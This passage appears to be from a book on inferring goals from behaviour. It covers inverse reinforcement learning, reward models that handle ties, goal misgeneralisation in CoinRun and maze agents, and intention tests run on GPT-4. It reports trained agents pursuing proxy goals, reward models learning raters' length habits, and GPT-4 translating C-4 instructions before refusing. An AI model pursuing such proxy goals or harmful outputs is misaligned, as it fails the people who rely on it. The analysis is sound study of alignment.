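The inference also depends on how long Alice is assumed to have been in the room. The longer she has been there, the more chances she has had to break the vase, so an intact vase is stronger evidence that she cares about it. But a long stay can weaken the evidence that she cares about a task. If she collected only two apples in 100 steps, she can't have wanted apples much.

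The grids were simple, and the experimenters told the robot how everything in them worked and which features might matter. The method also misses whatever people value but did not bring about. Shah and colleagues point out that we want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but it does so despite what people do, so a robot could not infer this preference from the state of the air.

### Why uncertain decisions can reveal more

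Alice's options differed in what they would do to the vase, but even a choice between very different outcomes can be uninformative if everyone would choose the same one. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of an official deciding whether to quarantine a traveller. If a perfectly accurate test shows that the traveller does not have the disease, no official will impose a quarantine, however much they fear an outbreak. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, officials who worry more about public health will decide differently from those who worry more about freedom of movement.

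Let $q$ be the probability that the traveller is sick. Let $c$, between 0 and 1, be the cost of confining a healthy person, and $1-c$ the cost of releasing a sick one. Confining the traveller has an expected cost of $c(1-q)$ and releasing them has an expected cost of $(1-c)q$. The official should therefore impose a quarantine when

$$(1-c)\,q \ge c\,(1-q), \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad q \ge c$$

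If $q$ is always 0 or 1, every value of $c$ leads to the same decisions, so no number of cases will reveal $c$. If $q$ varies, the learner can look for the value of $q$ at which the decisions change. An official who confines travellers with a 30 per cent chance of being sick and releases those with a 25 per cent chance has a $c$ between 0.25 and 0.30. The official therefore thinks releasing a sick traveller is between 2.3 and 3 times as bad as confining a healthy one.

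Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions the learner needs is proportional to $1/(p_c\,\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error the learner will tolerate and $p_c$ measures how common cases near the threshold are. Halving either $\varepsilon$ or $p_c$ roughly doubles the number of decisions needed. Uncertainty helps because the official has to weigh one mistake against another, which is unnecessary in a clear case.

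The main analysis assumes that both the learner and the official know the probability of illness in each case. If the official believes that a cough means a 40 per cent chance of illness when the true figure is 20 per cent, a quarantine will make the official look more cautious than they are.

### Separating what people want from how well they plan

So far the learner has known how the agent turns rewards into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that doesn't know this. They call the mapping from a reward function to a policy a *planner*. The learner sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward function.

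For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: consider a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. If a guest walks to the kitchen every afternoon and makes tea, all of these explanations fit perfectly:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Tea | Fairly well |
| To avoid tea | As badly as she would plan well if she wanted it |
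| To do exactly what she does at each moment | By taking whatever action is most rewarding now |
| Nothing | By following a program that takes no account of what she wants |

A helpful robot would bring her tea if it accepted the first explanation and pour the tea away if it accepted the second. Watching her in more houses doesn't help the robot choose an explanation, because the program in the last row may be elaborate enough to find tea in any house and so predict her behaviour as well as the first explanation does.

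Preferring the simplest explanation gives the learner little reason to reject the last two rows of the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last two rows need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to this minimum.

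A realistic explanation must also identify which of the guest's actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such details make the true explanation much longer than the degenerate ones, but they call this a conjecture, and their case for it is mostly qualitative.

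The second row of the table doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a couple of minus signs, so the reversed explanation is always about as simple as the true one. Under the softmax rule, for example, behaviour depends only on $\beta$ multiplied by the reward, so a guest who likes tea and has $\beta$ at 1 acts exactly like one who hates tea and has $\beta$ at $-1$. People don't consider the second possibility because they assume that $\beta$ is positive when they use the rule.

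This is strong evidence that behaviour and simplicity are not enough to learn people's values, but Armstrong and Mindermann say there is no reason for despair. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few will be enough. They mention one early attempt in which a learner starts by assuming that people are noisily rational and then adjusts its model of the planner to fit their behaviour.

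A different reply is that apparent irrationality may be the best use of limited time and brainpower. If so, the learner could derive people's planners from those limits. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this seems extremely difficult in practice and wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

Laidlaw and Russell show that a learner can sometimes recover exact preferences from imperfect decisions. Their decision-maker may, for example, ignore some of the evidence, but uses the best rule available given that restriction. With enough uncertain cases, the learner can find $c$, and under some further conditions it can do so without knowing which evidence the person ignored. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result because it limits the possible planners. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that the person prefers right decisions to wrong ones, which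 rules out the reversed explanation.

That assumption seems safe for most people most of the time. Assuming that the guest's actions tend to get her what she wants rules out the second and fourth explanations of her tea-making, but not the third, in which she wants each action for its own sake and performs it perfectly. To reject the third, the learner also has to assume that people mostly care about outcomes rather than the particular movements that lead to them. The infants in Woodward's experiment seem to have assumed something similar when they expected the person to reach for the same toy in a new place.

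## Choosing situations in which different goals lead to different choices

An observer who can rearrange the house can set up an informative choice for the guest instead of waiting for one. If both corridors lead to the kitchen, the observer can reroute one to the library and watch again. To compare arrangements in advance, the observer needs a measure of how much the guest's choice is likely to reveal in each.

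### Expected information gain

The usual measure starts from uncertainty, which information theorists count in *bits*. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and an event that is certain to happen has none. If an agent takes each action $a$ with probability $P(a)$, the uncertainty about her choice is

$$H(a) = -\sum_a P(a)\log_2 P(a)$$

The *expected information gain* is this uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the observer knew her goal:

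$$H(a) - \sum_g P(g)\,H(a \mid g)$$

The subtraction matters because a choice can be hard to predict when the agent doesn't care which option she takes. The result also equals how much, on average, seeing the choice will reduce the observer's uncertainty about the goal.

The table uses the same values as before, with tea and a book equally likely at the start. In every row except the last, the guest has to leave the sitting room.

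| Arrangement | Uncertainty about her choice (bits) | Uncertainty if her goal were known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both corridors to the kitchen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Left to the kitchen, right to the library | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Left to a hall with doors to both rooms, right to the garden | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Both to the kitchen, and she may stay seated | 1.58 | 1.34 | 0.24 |

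Her choice is hardest to predict in the last row, but it reveals only a third as much about her goal as it does in the second. Adding an option can also lower the gain. If the corridors lead to different rooms, letting her stay seated lowers it from 0.72 to 0.64, because she would stay seated 11 per cent of the time whichever room she wanted.

### Why one criterion preferred identical options

Roboticists face the same problem when a robot learns by asking questions. A household robot might show its owner two ways of picking up a plate and ask which is better, but it first has to choose which two to show.

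A popular criterion for choosing questions was *volume removal*. The robot gives each candidate reward function a weight. After an answer, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that answer under that reward function. Volume removal selects the question that is expected to remove the most total weight. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that a question with identical options maximises this criterion, although the answer teaches the robot nothing.

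Volume removal goes wrong in the corridor example. Tea and a book each start with a weight of 0.5. If both corridors lead to the kitchen, a left turn has probability one half under either goal, so both weights fall to 0.25. This removes half the total weight but leaves the odds even. If the corridors lead to different rooms, a left turn leaves weights of 0.476 and 0.024. This also removes half the total, so the two houses score equally under volume removal. With two options, the expected removal can never exceed one half, so no question can score higher than one with identical options.

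The mistake is measuring the weights before rescaling them to add up to 1. Rescaling turns 0.25 and 0.25 back into 0.5 and 0.5. Information gain avoids this because it gives identical options a score of 0, the lowest possible, and takes about as much computation.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the search for the best question usually got stuck at one that scored slightly lower but was more useful. Even then, the questions could be very hard to answer. For example, if the robot's estimate of the owner's preferred speed ranges from 0 to 10 metres per second, it can halve the range by asking the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, which look the same to a person.

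Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria in four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing an object into a basket. They drew 100 reward functions at random and measured how closely the learned function matched the true one after each question. Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning in all four tasks, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers.

They then tested people, 15 on the driving and tossing simulations and 12 on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order and rated how easy they were. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also had significantly fewer pairs they could not tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from the information-gain questions. The samples were small. The experimenters had also asked people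 to rank the relevant features beforehand to make their answers more consistent, which may have made learning easier for the robot than it would be in a home.

Questions also take up people's time. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and prove that the robot should stop when even the best question has a negative net value. Continuing can't help, because further answers never make a question more informative, on average, than it is now. In the guest example, a first walk with the corridors leading to different rooms gives 0.72 bits of information. A second gives only 0.16, because the first has already removed most of the uncertainty about the guest's goal. An observer who sets the penalty for arranging a walk at 0.2 bits should therefore watch once and stop.

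### Designing environments to learn a reward function

Behaviour in a single environment usually fits many reward functions, but a learner that can choose the environments can quickly narrow down the possibilities. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows how to do this with a binary search.

Suppose the value to the guest of being in the library, relative to the sitting room, is between -1 and 1. The learner puts her in the library, where she can stay or leave for the sitting room. If she stays, the library is worth at least as much to her as the sitting room. The learner then attaches a known penalty of 0.5 to the library. If she leaves, the library without the penalty is worth between 0 and 0.5 more to her than the sitting room. Each task halves the range, so ten tasks shrink it from 2 to about 0.002. The learner can run this search for every room at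 the same time, so a larger house doesn't need more tasks.

This is Savage's small-bonus test with the bonus adjusted after each answer. It requires a perfectly rational guest and a learner that can set up any task, which Amin and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. If someone else chooses the tasks, the learner may keep seeing the same one and never identify the reward function. It can still copy what the guest did last time, and Amin and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many times she would have to correct it, whatever the sequence of tasks.

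Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead select environments from a limited set. Their learner picks the environment where its current best policy would fall furthest short, on average, of the best policy for each reward function that is still possible. Unlike picking the environment where the learner is most uncertain, this doesn't waste demonstrations on rewards that would never affect anyone's behaviour. It also avoids impossible environments, where every policy does equally badly.

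In one experiment, an expert had to reach any of three goal squares in a maze while avoiding lava, and the learner could add or move obstacles. In a fixed maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never identified the other two. When the learner designed the mazes, it located all three goals and most of the lava after two demonstrations in each of three mazes. Random obstacles didn't work nearly as well, and some random mazes had no route to any goal.

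The advantage over random environments was less consistent in harder tasks. Kleine Buening and colleagues gave each method below 50 demonstrations, then tested the learned reward functions in new environments. A score of 100 matches the expert, and 0 matches random behaviour.

| Task | Environments chosen by the learner | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
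| Hopping robot | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| Running robot | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimming robot | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Observing the expert in several environments worked better than observing it in one in nearly every case, but choosing the environments carefully helped only in the maze and the swimming task. Two methods that simply copied the expert in one environment did even better at swimming, scoring 110 and 130. These results therefore support using several environments more strongly than they support this way of choosing them.

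### Making a goal visible early

Sometimes the observer needs to know the goal before the agent reaches it. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) examines how to alter an environment so that any agent shows its goal as soon as possible. Its measure, *worst case distinctiveness*, is the largest number of steps an agent can take along a shortest route to one goal while still on a shortest route to another.

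In a three-by-three grid, the guest starts in the middle of the bottom row. The kitchen is in the top left corner and the library is in the top right. She moves one square at a time, so each room is three steps away, two up (U) and one left (L) or right (R), in any order.

| Barrier | Shortest routes to the kitchen | Shortest routes to the library | Worst case distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | LUU, ULU, UUL | RUU, URU, UUR | 2 |
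| Above the centre square | LUU, ULU | RUU, URU | 1 |
| Above her starting square | LUU | RUU | 0 |

Without a barrier, she can go up twice before she has to turn. A barrier directly above her starting square takes away the first step up, which suited both goals equally well, so she has to turn at once. Neither room is any further away than before. If she is equally likely to take any of the shortest routes to her room, the expected information gain from her first step rises from one third of a bit to one bit.

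Keren and colleagues give a larger example, an airport hall in which passengers can walk four steps before turning towards domestic or international flights. One well-placed barrier reduces the four steps to zero. They allow only changes that don't lengthen the shortest route to any goal, since passengers would object to a longer one.

To calculate the measure, they have a planner move two imaginary agents, one to each goal, and count each step the agents take together as very slightly shorter than a step taken separately. The difference is too small to make a longer route worthwhile, so the agents stay together for as long as their shortest routes allow.

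Keren and colleagues tested their method for reducing the measure on four kinds of problem, allowing up to 30 minutes per problem. It found an improvement in 47 per cent of problems of one kind and in 9 to 21 per cent of problems of the other three kinds. So in many environments it may be impossible to reveal the goal sooner without making someone walk further.

The method also assumes that agents always take a shortest route. A guest who goes up, back down and then left is not following a shortest route to any goal, so the measure is no longer an upper limit on how long she can keep her goal hidden.

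### When people set the choice themselves

People can also choose what options to give each other. *Active Iterative Social Inference in Multi-Trial Signaling Games* (Achimova, Scontras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do this well. Participants saw three objects that varied in colour, shape and texture, and asked a simulated listener for one of them using a single word, such as "red". The listener picked her favourite among the objects that fitted the word, and the participants tried to work out her preferences, such as which shapes she liked.

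A useful request leaves the listener with objects that differ in the feature the participant wants to learn about. If the participant asks for a red object and only one is red, the listener has no choice. If two are red but both are circles, her choice can't reveal anything about shapes.

The analysis included 95 people, who each made 16 requests. About 84 per cent of them beat chance in how often they chose words that fitted several objects, and 55 per cent did so by a wide margin. People who made more informative requests learned more about the listener, and request quality accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in their scores. Better requests may not have caused all of that difference, since someone who is paying attention will probably both make better requests and draw better conclusions from the answers.

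In a separate experiment, Achimova and colleagues chose the requests for 55 other participants. When the requests revealed the listener's full ranking, these participants identified her favourite in 50 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for people who had made equally revealing requests themselves. Choosing the request may have helped people understand what the answer meant. But the two groups came from different recruitment sites, and the 72 per cent covers only rounds in which people had made good requests. Some people also avoid ambiguity when they could use it; in earlier work by Achimova and colleagues, a substantial group consistently chose words that fitted only one object.

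### Ties in the comparisons used to train language models

Language model developers rely on a similar kind of choice. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then train a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a numerical score, to predict raters' choices, and they use its scores to train the language model.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard reward model, which uses the *Bradley–Terry* rule. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two answers, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

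$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

This is the softmax rule for two options with the consistency parameter at 1. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that only the difference between the scores matters. Anything that adds equally to both scores cancels, as the aubergine would if every lunch box contained it. The choice of pairs therefore limits what the reward model can learn. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the model may learn to avoid crude faults without learning anything about subtle truthfulness.

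The Bradley–Terry rule has no option for rating two answers as equally good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this limitation first. A rater who has to choose between equivalent answers is like the guest who can take either of two corridors to the kitchen. If raters choose at random, their choices are noise. Over many ratings of the same pair, the noise would average out to a difference of zero, but a single rating pushes the two scores apart, and only the other comparisons limit the gap.

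Raters who break ties by habit cause a worse problem, because more data doesn't remove it. Suppose they pick the longer of two equally good answers 70 per cent of the time. The best-fitting difference is then $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85, in favour of the longer answer. The reward model will treat the habit as a preference, and the language model will learn to write longer answers. (Raters may also prefer long answers for a good reason, such as extra information, and the verdicts alone can't separate the two.)

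One remedy is to let raters call a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adds ties to a method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. One version uses the *Rao–Kupper* rule, in which

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha - (r_1 - r_2)}}$$

The probability of preferring the second answer has the same form with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. The larger $\alpha$ is, the bigger a difference must be for raters to notice it reliably. Bıyık and colleagues used the same rule to give their simulated participants an "About Equal" option.

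With $\alpha$ at 1, raters call a tie 46 per cent of the time when the scores are equal and 10 per cent of the time when they differ by 3. A tie therefore favours the answers being equally good over their being 3 apart by about 4.6 to 1, evidence that would be lost if raters had to pick a winner.

Recent evidence from video generation suggests that this matters in practice. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports that the standard rule often gave large score differences to pairs that raters called ties, while a rule that allows for ties kept those differences near zero and still separated clear winners from losers.

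*RewardBench 2* (2025) tests reward models for the same fault, using questions with several correct answers. If asked for a prime number below ten, for example, the answers 2, 3, 5 and 7 should all score higher than 8. The gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the spread among the right ones, so that training pushes the language model towards being correct more than towards any particular correct answer. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) left out this part of the test because its judges had to select a single best answer.

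Language models used as raters can also call too few ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25 per cent of single-turn questions. It agreed with people's clear preferences 436 more times than a method that checked answers for relevant facts, but it also reversed them 285 more times. So when people had a clear preference, only about 60 per cent of GPT-4.1's extra verdicts matched it, which is not much better than chance. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and newer ones may be better at recognising ties.

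A tie between two models' answers is much weaker evidence that the models are equally good than that the answers are. On public sites where people compare two models' answers, 30 to 40 per cent of contests end in a draw, and the usual rating systems then move the two models' ratings closer together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that ignoring draws improved predictions of later results by 1 to 3 per cent in three datasets. A likely reason is that some questions are so easy that any decent model answers them well. A draw on such a question doesn't show how the models compare, just as a guest's left turn doesn't show where they want to go if both turns lead to the kitchen.

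### The costs of arranging a choice

Precise measurement requires choices between options of nearly equal value. In Amin and colleagues' binary search, each task brings the value of staying closer to the value of leaving. A perfectly rational guest would still choose correctly, but one who follows the softmax rule would choose almost at random, as she did when the bonus in Savage's test was small. If two options differ by 0.1 and the consistency parameter is 1, one choice provides only about 0.002 bits about which is better. The search would stall long before its tenth step unless the observer repeated each task many times.

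Artificial situations have different drawbacks. Expected information gain counts only the goals on the observer's list, so an arrangement that is ideal for finding out whether a guest wants tea or a book may reveal nothing about her interest in paintings. The arrangement may also give her a new reason for her choice, such as curiosity about a rebuilt corridor. People may also reason differently in a laboratory game than they do elsewhere, and Achimova and colleagues describe their own task as somewhat artificial.

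An agent who knows about the test may also act differently because of it. A later paper by Keren and colleagues, *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (2015), extends worst case distinctiveness to agents who leave the best route, whether intentionally or naively. Suppose the guest knows that someone is watching and wants to seem well read, so when she wants tea, she acts half the time as though she wanted a book. A left turn still favours tea by 10.5 to 1, because a guest who wants a book has no reason to fake an interest in tea. But a right turn now favours a book by only 1.9 to 1, and the expected information gain drops from 0.72 bits to 0.21. An observer who doesn't allow for the pretence would still think the right turn favoured a book by 20 to 1.

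## Testing what an AI system is aiming at

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play it. A network earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

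An agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to reach the right-hand end play all of these levels the same way. The likelihood ratio between the two goals is therefore 1, however many levels an observer watches. Training could not distinguish between the two goals either, because it rewarded both equally.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The trained agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided enemies and obstacles, so it had kept its skills but was using them to reach somewhere other than the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

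Moving the coin ruled out one explanation but left others. For example, the agent might have been heading for the wall, which was also at the end of every level. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to show that "move right" explained its behaviour better than "move to the wall".

### What later work found

The CoinRun experiment is old and used small networks, but its basic result has held up. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the agent again typically ran past a coin in the middle of the level. An agent that had trained with coins spread across the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

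In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, but an agent that ignored the coin would have run into it 55.50 per cent of the time. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

Getting the coin is therefore weak evidence that the coin is the agent's goal. If an agent with that goal would get the coin in 95 per cent of levels, each coin collected favours that goal over ignoring the coin by only 1.7 to 1, while each coin missed counts against it by about 9 to 1.

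The same paper describes another agent that went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck. This agent had continued to learn in the test levels, without receiving any rewards there, so it had seen levels in which the coin was not at the right-hand end. The standard agent had never seen such levels.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. An ideal observer would also learn quickly from such levels, since only they distinguish the two goals. But agents in training do not always learn as an ideal observer would. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even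 though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which suggests they had learned to pursue keys even when more keys were no longer useful for getting the reward.

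### If the outcome were guaranteed

Moving the coin separates two goals by making them require different actions. Another test is to ask whether the agent would still have a reason to act as it did if it were going to get a particular outcome anyway. If not, that outcome was probably why it acted.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn this into a definition. Let $a$ be the action the agent took and $R$ a set of alternatives to compare it with. Let $Y$ be a set of outcome variables, such as whether someone lives and whether a payment arrives, and $Y_a$ the values they would have if the agent did $a$. The agent intends to affect the variables in $Y$ if

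$$\mathbb{E}[u(a)] \le \max_{a' \in R} \mathbb{E}[u(a' \text{ with } Y \text{ fixed at } Y_a)]$$

and no smaller part of $Y$ satisfies this condition. In words, once $Y$ is settled, some alternative is at least as good as what the agent did. To intend a particular outcome, the agent must also consider it possible and prefer it to the other possible values of the same variable. A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient survives, but intends only survival, even if the patient dies.

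*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that separates an intended effect from a side effect. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Suppose he values the money at 10, starting the fire in itself at −2, and the loss of her car at −1. Burning the garage is then worth 7 to him in total, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, so he would not start the fire. The money is therefore an intended effect. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth −1, so he would still start the fire. The destruction of her car is therefore a side effect, which he foresaw but did not intend.

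### When either outcome would be reason enough

The simple version of the test, which guarantees one outcome at a time, fails when an agent has two reasons to act and either would be enough. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. Each death adds 50 to his utility, and going to jail would subtract 200. If he has a 10 per cent chance of jail, that risk lowers his expected utility by 20, which is less than he gains from either death.

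| What would happen anyway | Value of planting the bomb | Value of not planting it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither death | 80 | 0 |
| Rufus dies | 80 | 50 |
| Sibella dies | 80 | 50 |
| Both die | 80 | 100 |

Louis would still plant the bomb if only Rufus, or only Sibella, were going to die anyway. Testing each death separately would therefore suggest that he intended neither. The full definition avoids this by also testing the deaths together. If both were going to die anyway, he would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intended both deaths.

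Testing combinations creates a different problem when one outcome causes another. In another example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a student studies to get good grades, which will also get her a job. Studying lowers her utility by 1, and the grades and the job each raise it by 10. If she were guaranteed the grades, she would get the job too and have no reason to study. Because the grades are sufficient by themselves, the definition counts the job as unintended, even though she values it just as much. They can get the more natural answer by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, but the result then depends on how the observer describes the situation.

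Which outcomes count as intended also depends on the alternatives in $R$. In a third example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and will impress his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with another job that pays the same but would please his parents, he intends only to impress her. He would earn the money in either job, so earning it doesn't count as intended, just as reaching the kitchen doesn't when both corridors lead there.

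### Outcomes the agent cannot affect

Ward and colleagues found a flaw in the earlier definition of intending a particular outcome. Suppose a system recommends videos to maximise viewing time, and it scores highest when users sometimes fall asleep with the app running. The earlier definition then implies that the system intends people to "watch" only when they are asleep, though it cannot bring this about.

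Their own definition considers each situation separately and fixes an outcome only in the situations where the agent intended it. They prove that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would have occurred under every policy available to it. If the guest has to leave the sitting room and both corridors lead to the kitchen, she does not intentionally cause her arrival there by turning left. The definition concerns the reasons for her choice, and although she may want tea very badly, that gave her no reason to go left instead of right.

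Observers can't usually inspect an AI system's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test. The observer arranges for the outcome to happen whatever the system does, then checks whether the system changes its behaviour. For CoinRun, they look at what happens when the coin is directly in front of the agent. The standard agent still goes to the end of the level, so the coin was not a sufficient reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places stops heading for the end, which suggests that it had been going there for the coin.

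### Trying the test on GPT-4

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural test to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When they told it to get a user to say "banana" and the user asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user had already mentioned a banana, it agreed that a banana was a good choice. If the user mentioned an apple instead, GPT-4 kept hinting. This control shows that GPT-4 did not stop hinting just because the user had named a fruit.

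In another case, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin, with a warning about allergies. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help. But GPT-4 would have given the same two answers if it had intended only to give the most useful advice for each situation.

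Ward and colleagues' last example is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4. They offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized that the instructions were for C-4 until the user named it, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone to make the explosive. Or it may have understood all along but given more weight to avoiding harm once the user named C-4.

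The added sentence both named C-4 and made it certain that the user knew how to make it. An observer could separate these two changes with a prompt in which the user names C-4 but does not claim to know how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that prompt too, the name would be enough to explain the refusal.

These demonstrations use only a few sample conversations, and a language model may change its answer at random. If it picks at random between two equally good answers, two runs of the same prompt will differ half the time. A single changed answer is therefore at most twice as likely from a system that intended the outcome as from one that picks at random. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test identifies an ideal agent's intentions, but their proof excludes random picking because it assumes that the agent departs from a baseline only to gain something. With a real model, an observer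 should repeat the original prompt many times to see how much the answers vary on their own.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

Both versions of the guaranteed-outcome test depend on what the agent would do in a different situation. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar idea to define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a company that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

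Their main example is a mouse on ice with a square on either side. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way 25 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.30. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped 75 per cent of the time, these figures would swap, and a mouse that wanted cheese should start trying to go left. A mouse that just liked going right would have no reason to do so.

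If the mouse slips exactly half the time, both choices give it an even chance of getting the cheese. It could then make either choice whether it loved or hated cheese, and moving the cheese would not help the observer tell which. To test for a goal, the observer has to change which action is best.

The mouse also has to know about the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating the trial until it has had time to learn. If they changed the ice only once, without warning, even a mouse that cared only about cheese would behave as before.

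Most trained networks do not meet this requirement, because they stop learning after training and cannot adapt when their actions start having different effects. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that such a network is generally not an agent. They do count the network and its training process together as an agent, because training under different conditions would have produced a different network. Similarly, a thermostat will not adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler.

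For CoinRun, this means the network adapted when Langosco and colleagues retrained it with coins in new places. The case is less clear for language models, because a model that is no longer being trained can still respond to information in its prompt, as GPT-4 did when its prompt mentioned the ambulance.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues' score is meant to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal, which Kenton and colleagues' definition does not do. The score compares a softmax model of the goal with random choice. A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores zero.

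The score is also zero when the system cannot influence the outcome, as with the mouse that gets cheese whichever way it runs. MacDermott and colleagues say this result shows that a system can never be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect. That is reasonable if goal-directedness means steering towards an outcome, but the mouse may still want the cheese, and it may run straight to it as soon as only one side has any. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating the score as a measure of evidence, and point out that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

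One test of the score used a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As the goal grew from one square to four, an optimal agent's score for reaching it went down, because a larger goal is easier to reach by accident and reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. When the score was calculated for whatever goal best fitted the agent's behaviour, it stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked as though it wanted only those.

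A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for cheese, because a negative consistency parameter predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving the score a minus sign in such cases. They also prove that, if an agent can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, it scores at least as high for that step as for the outcome. If the guest can get tea only by being in the kitchen, she scores at least as high for being in the kitchen as for tea. Her behaviour in that case does not show which of the two she wants for its own sake.

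Choosing which outcomes to measure is especially hard when the system is a language model. Any system that always gives the same answer to the same prompt gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly those answers. That goal explains as little as saying that the guest wants to do exactly what she does at each moment. The observer therefore has to measure something beyond the text, such as whether the user ends up saying "banana".

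*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition on conceptual and technical grounds, and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It argues that looking for goals inside a network does not solve the problem, because researchers still have to decide what counts as a goal. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with many interacting agents.

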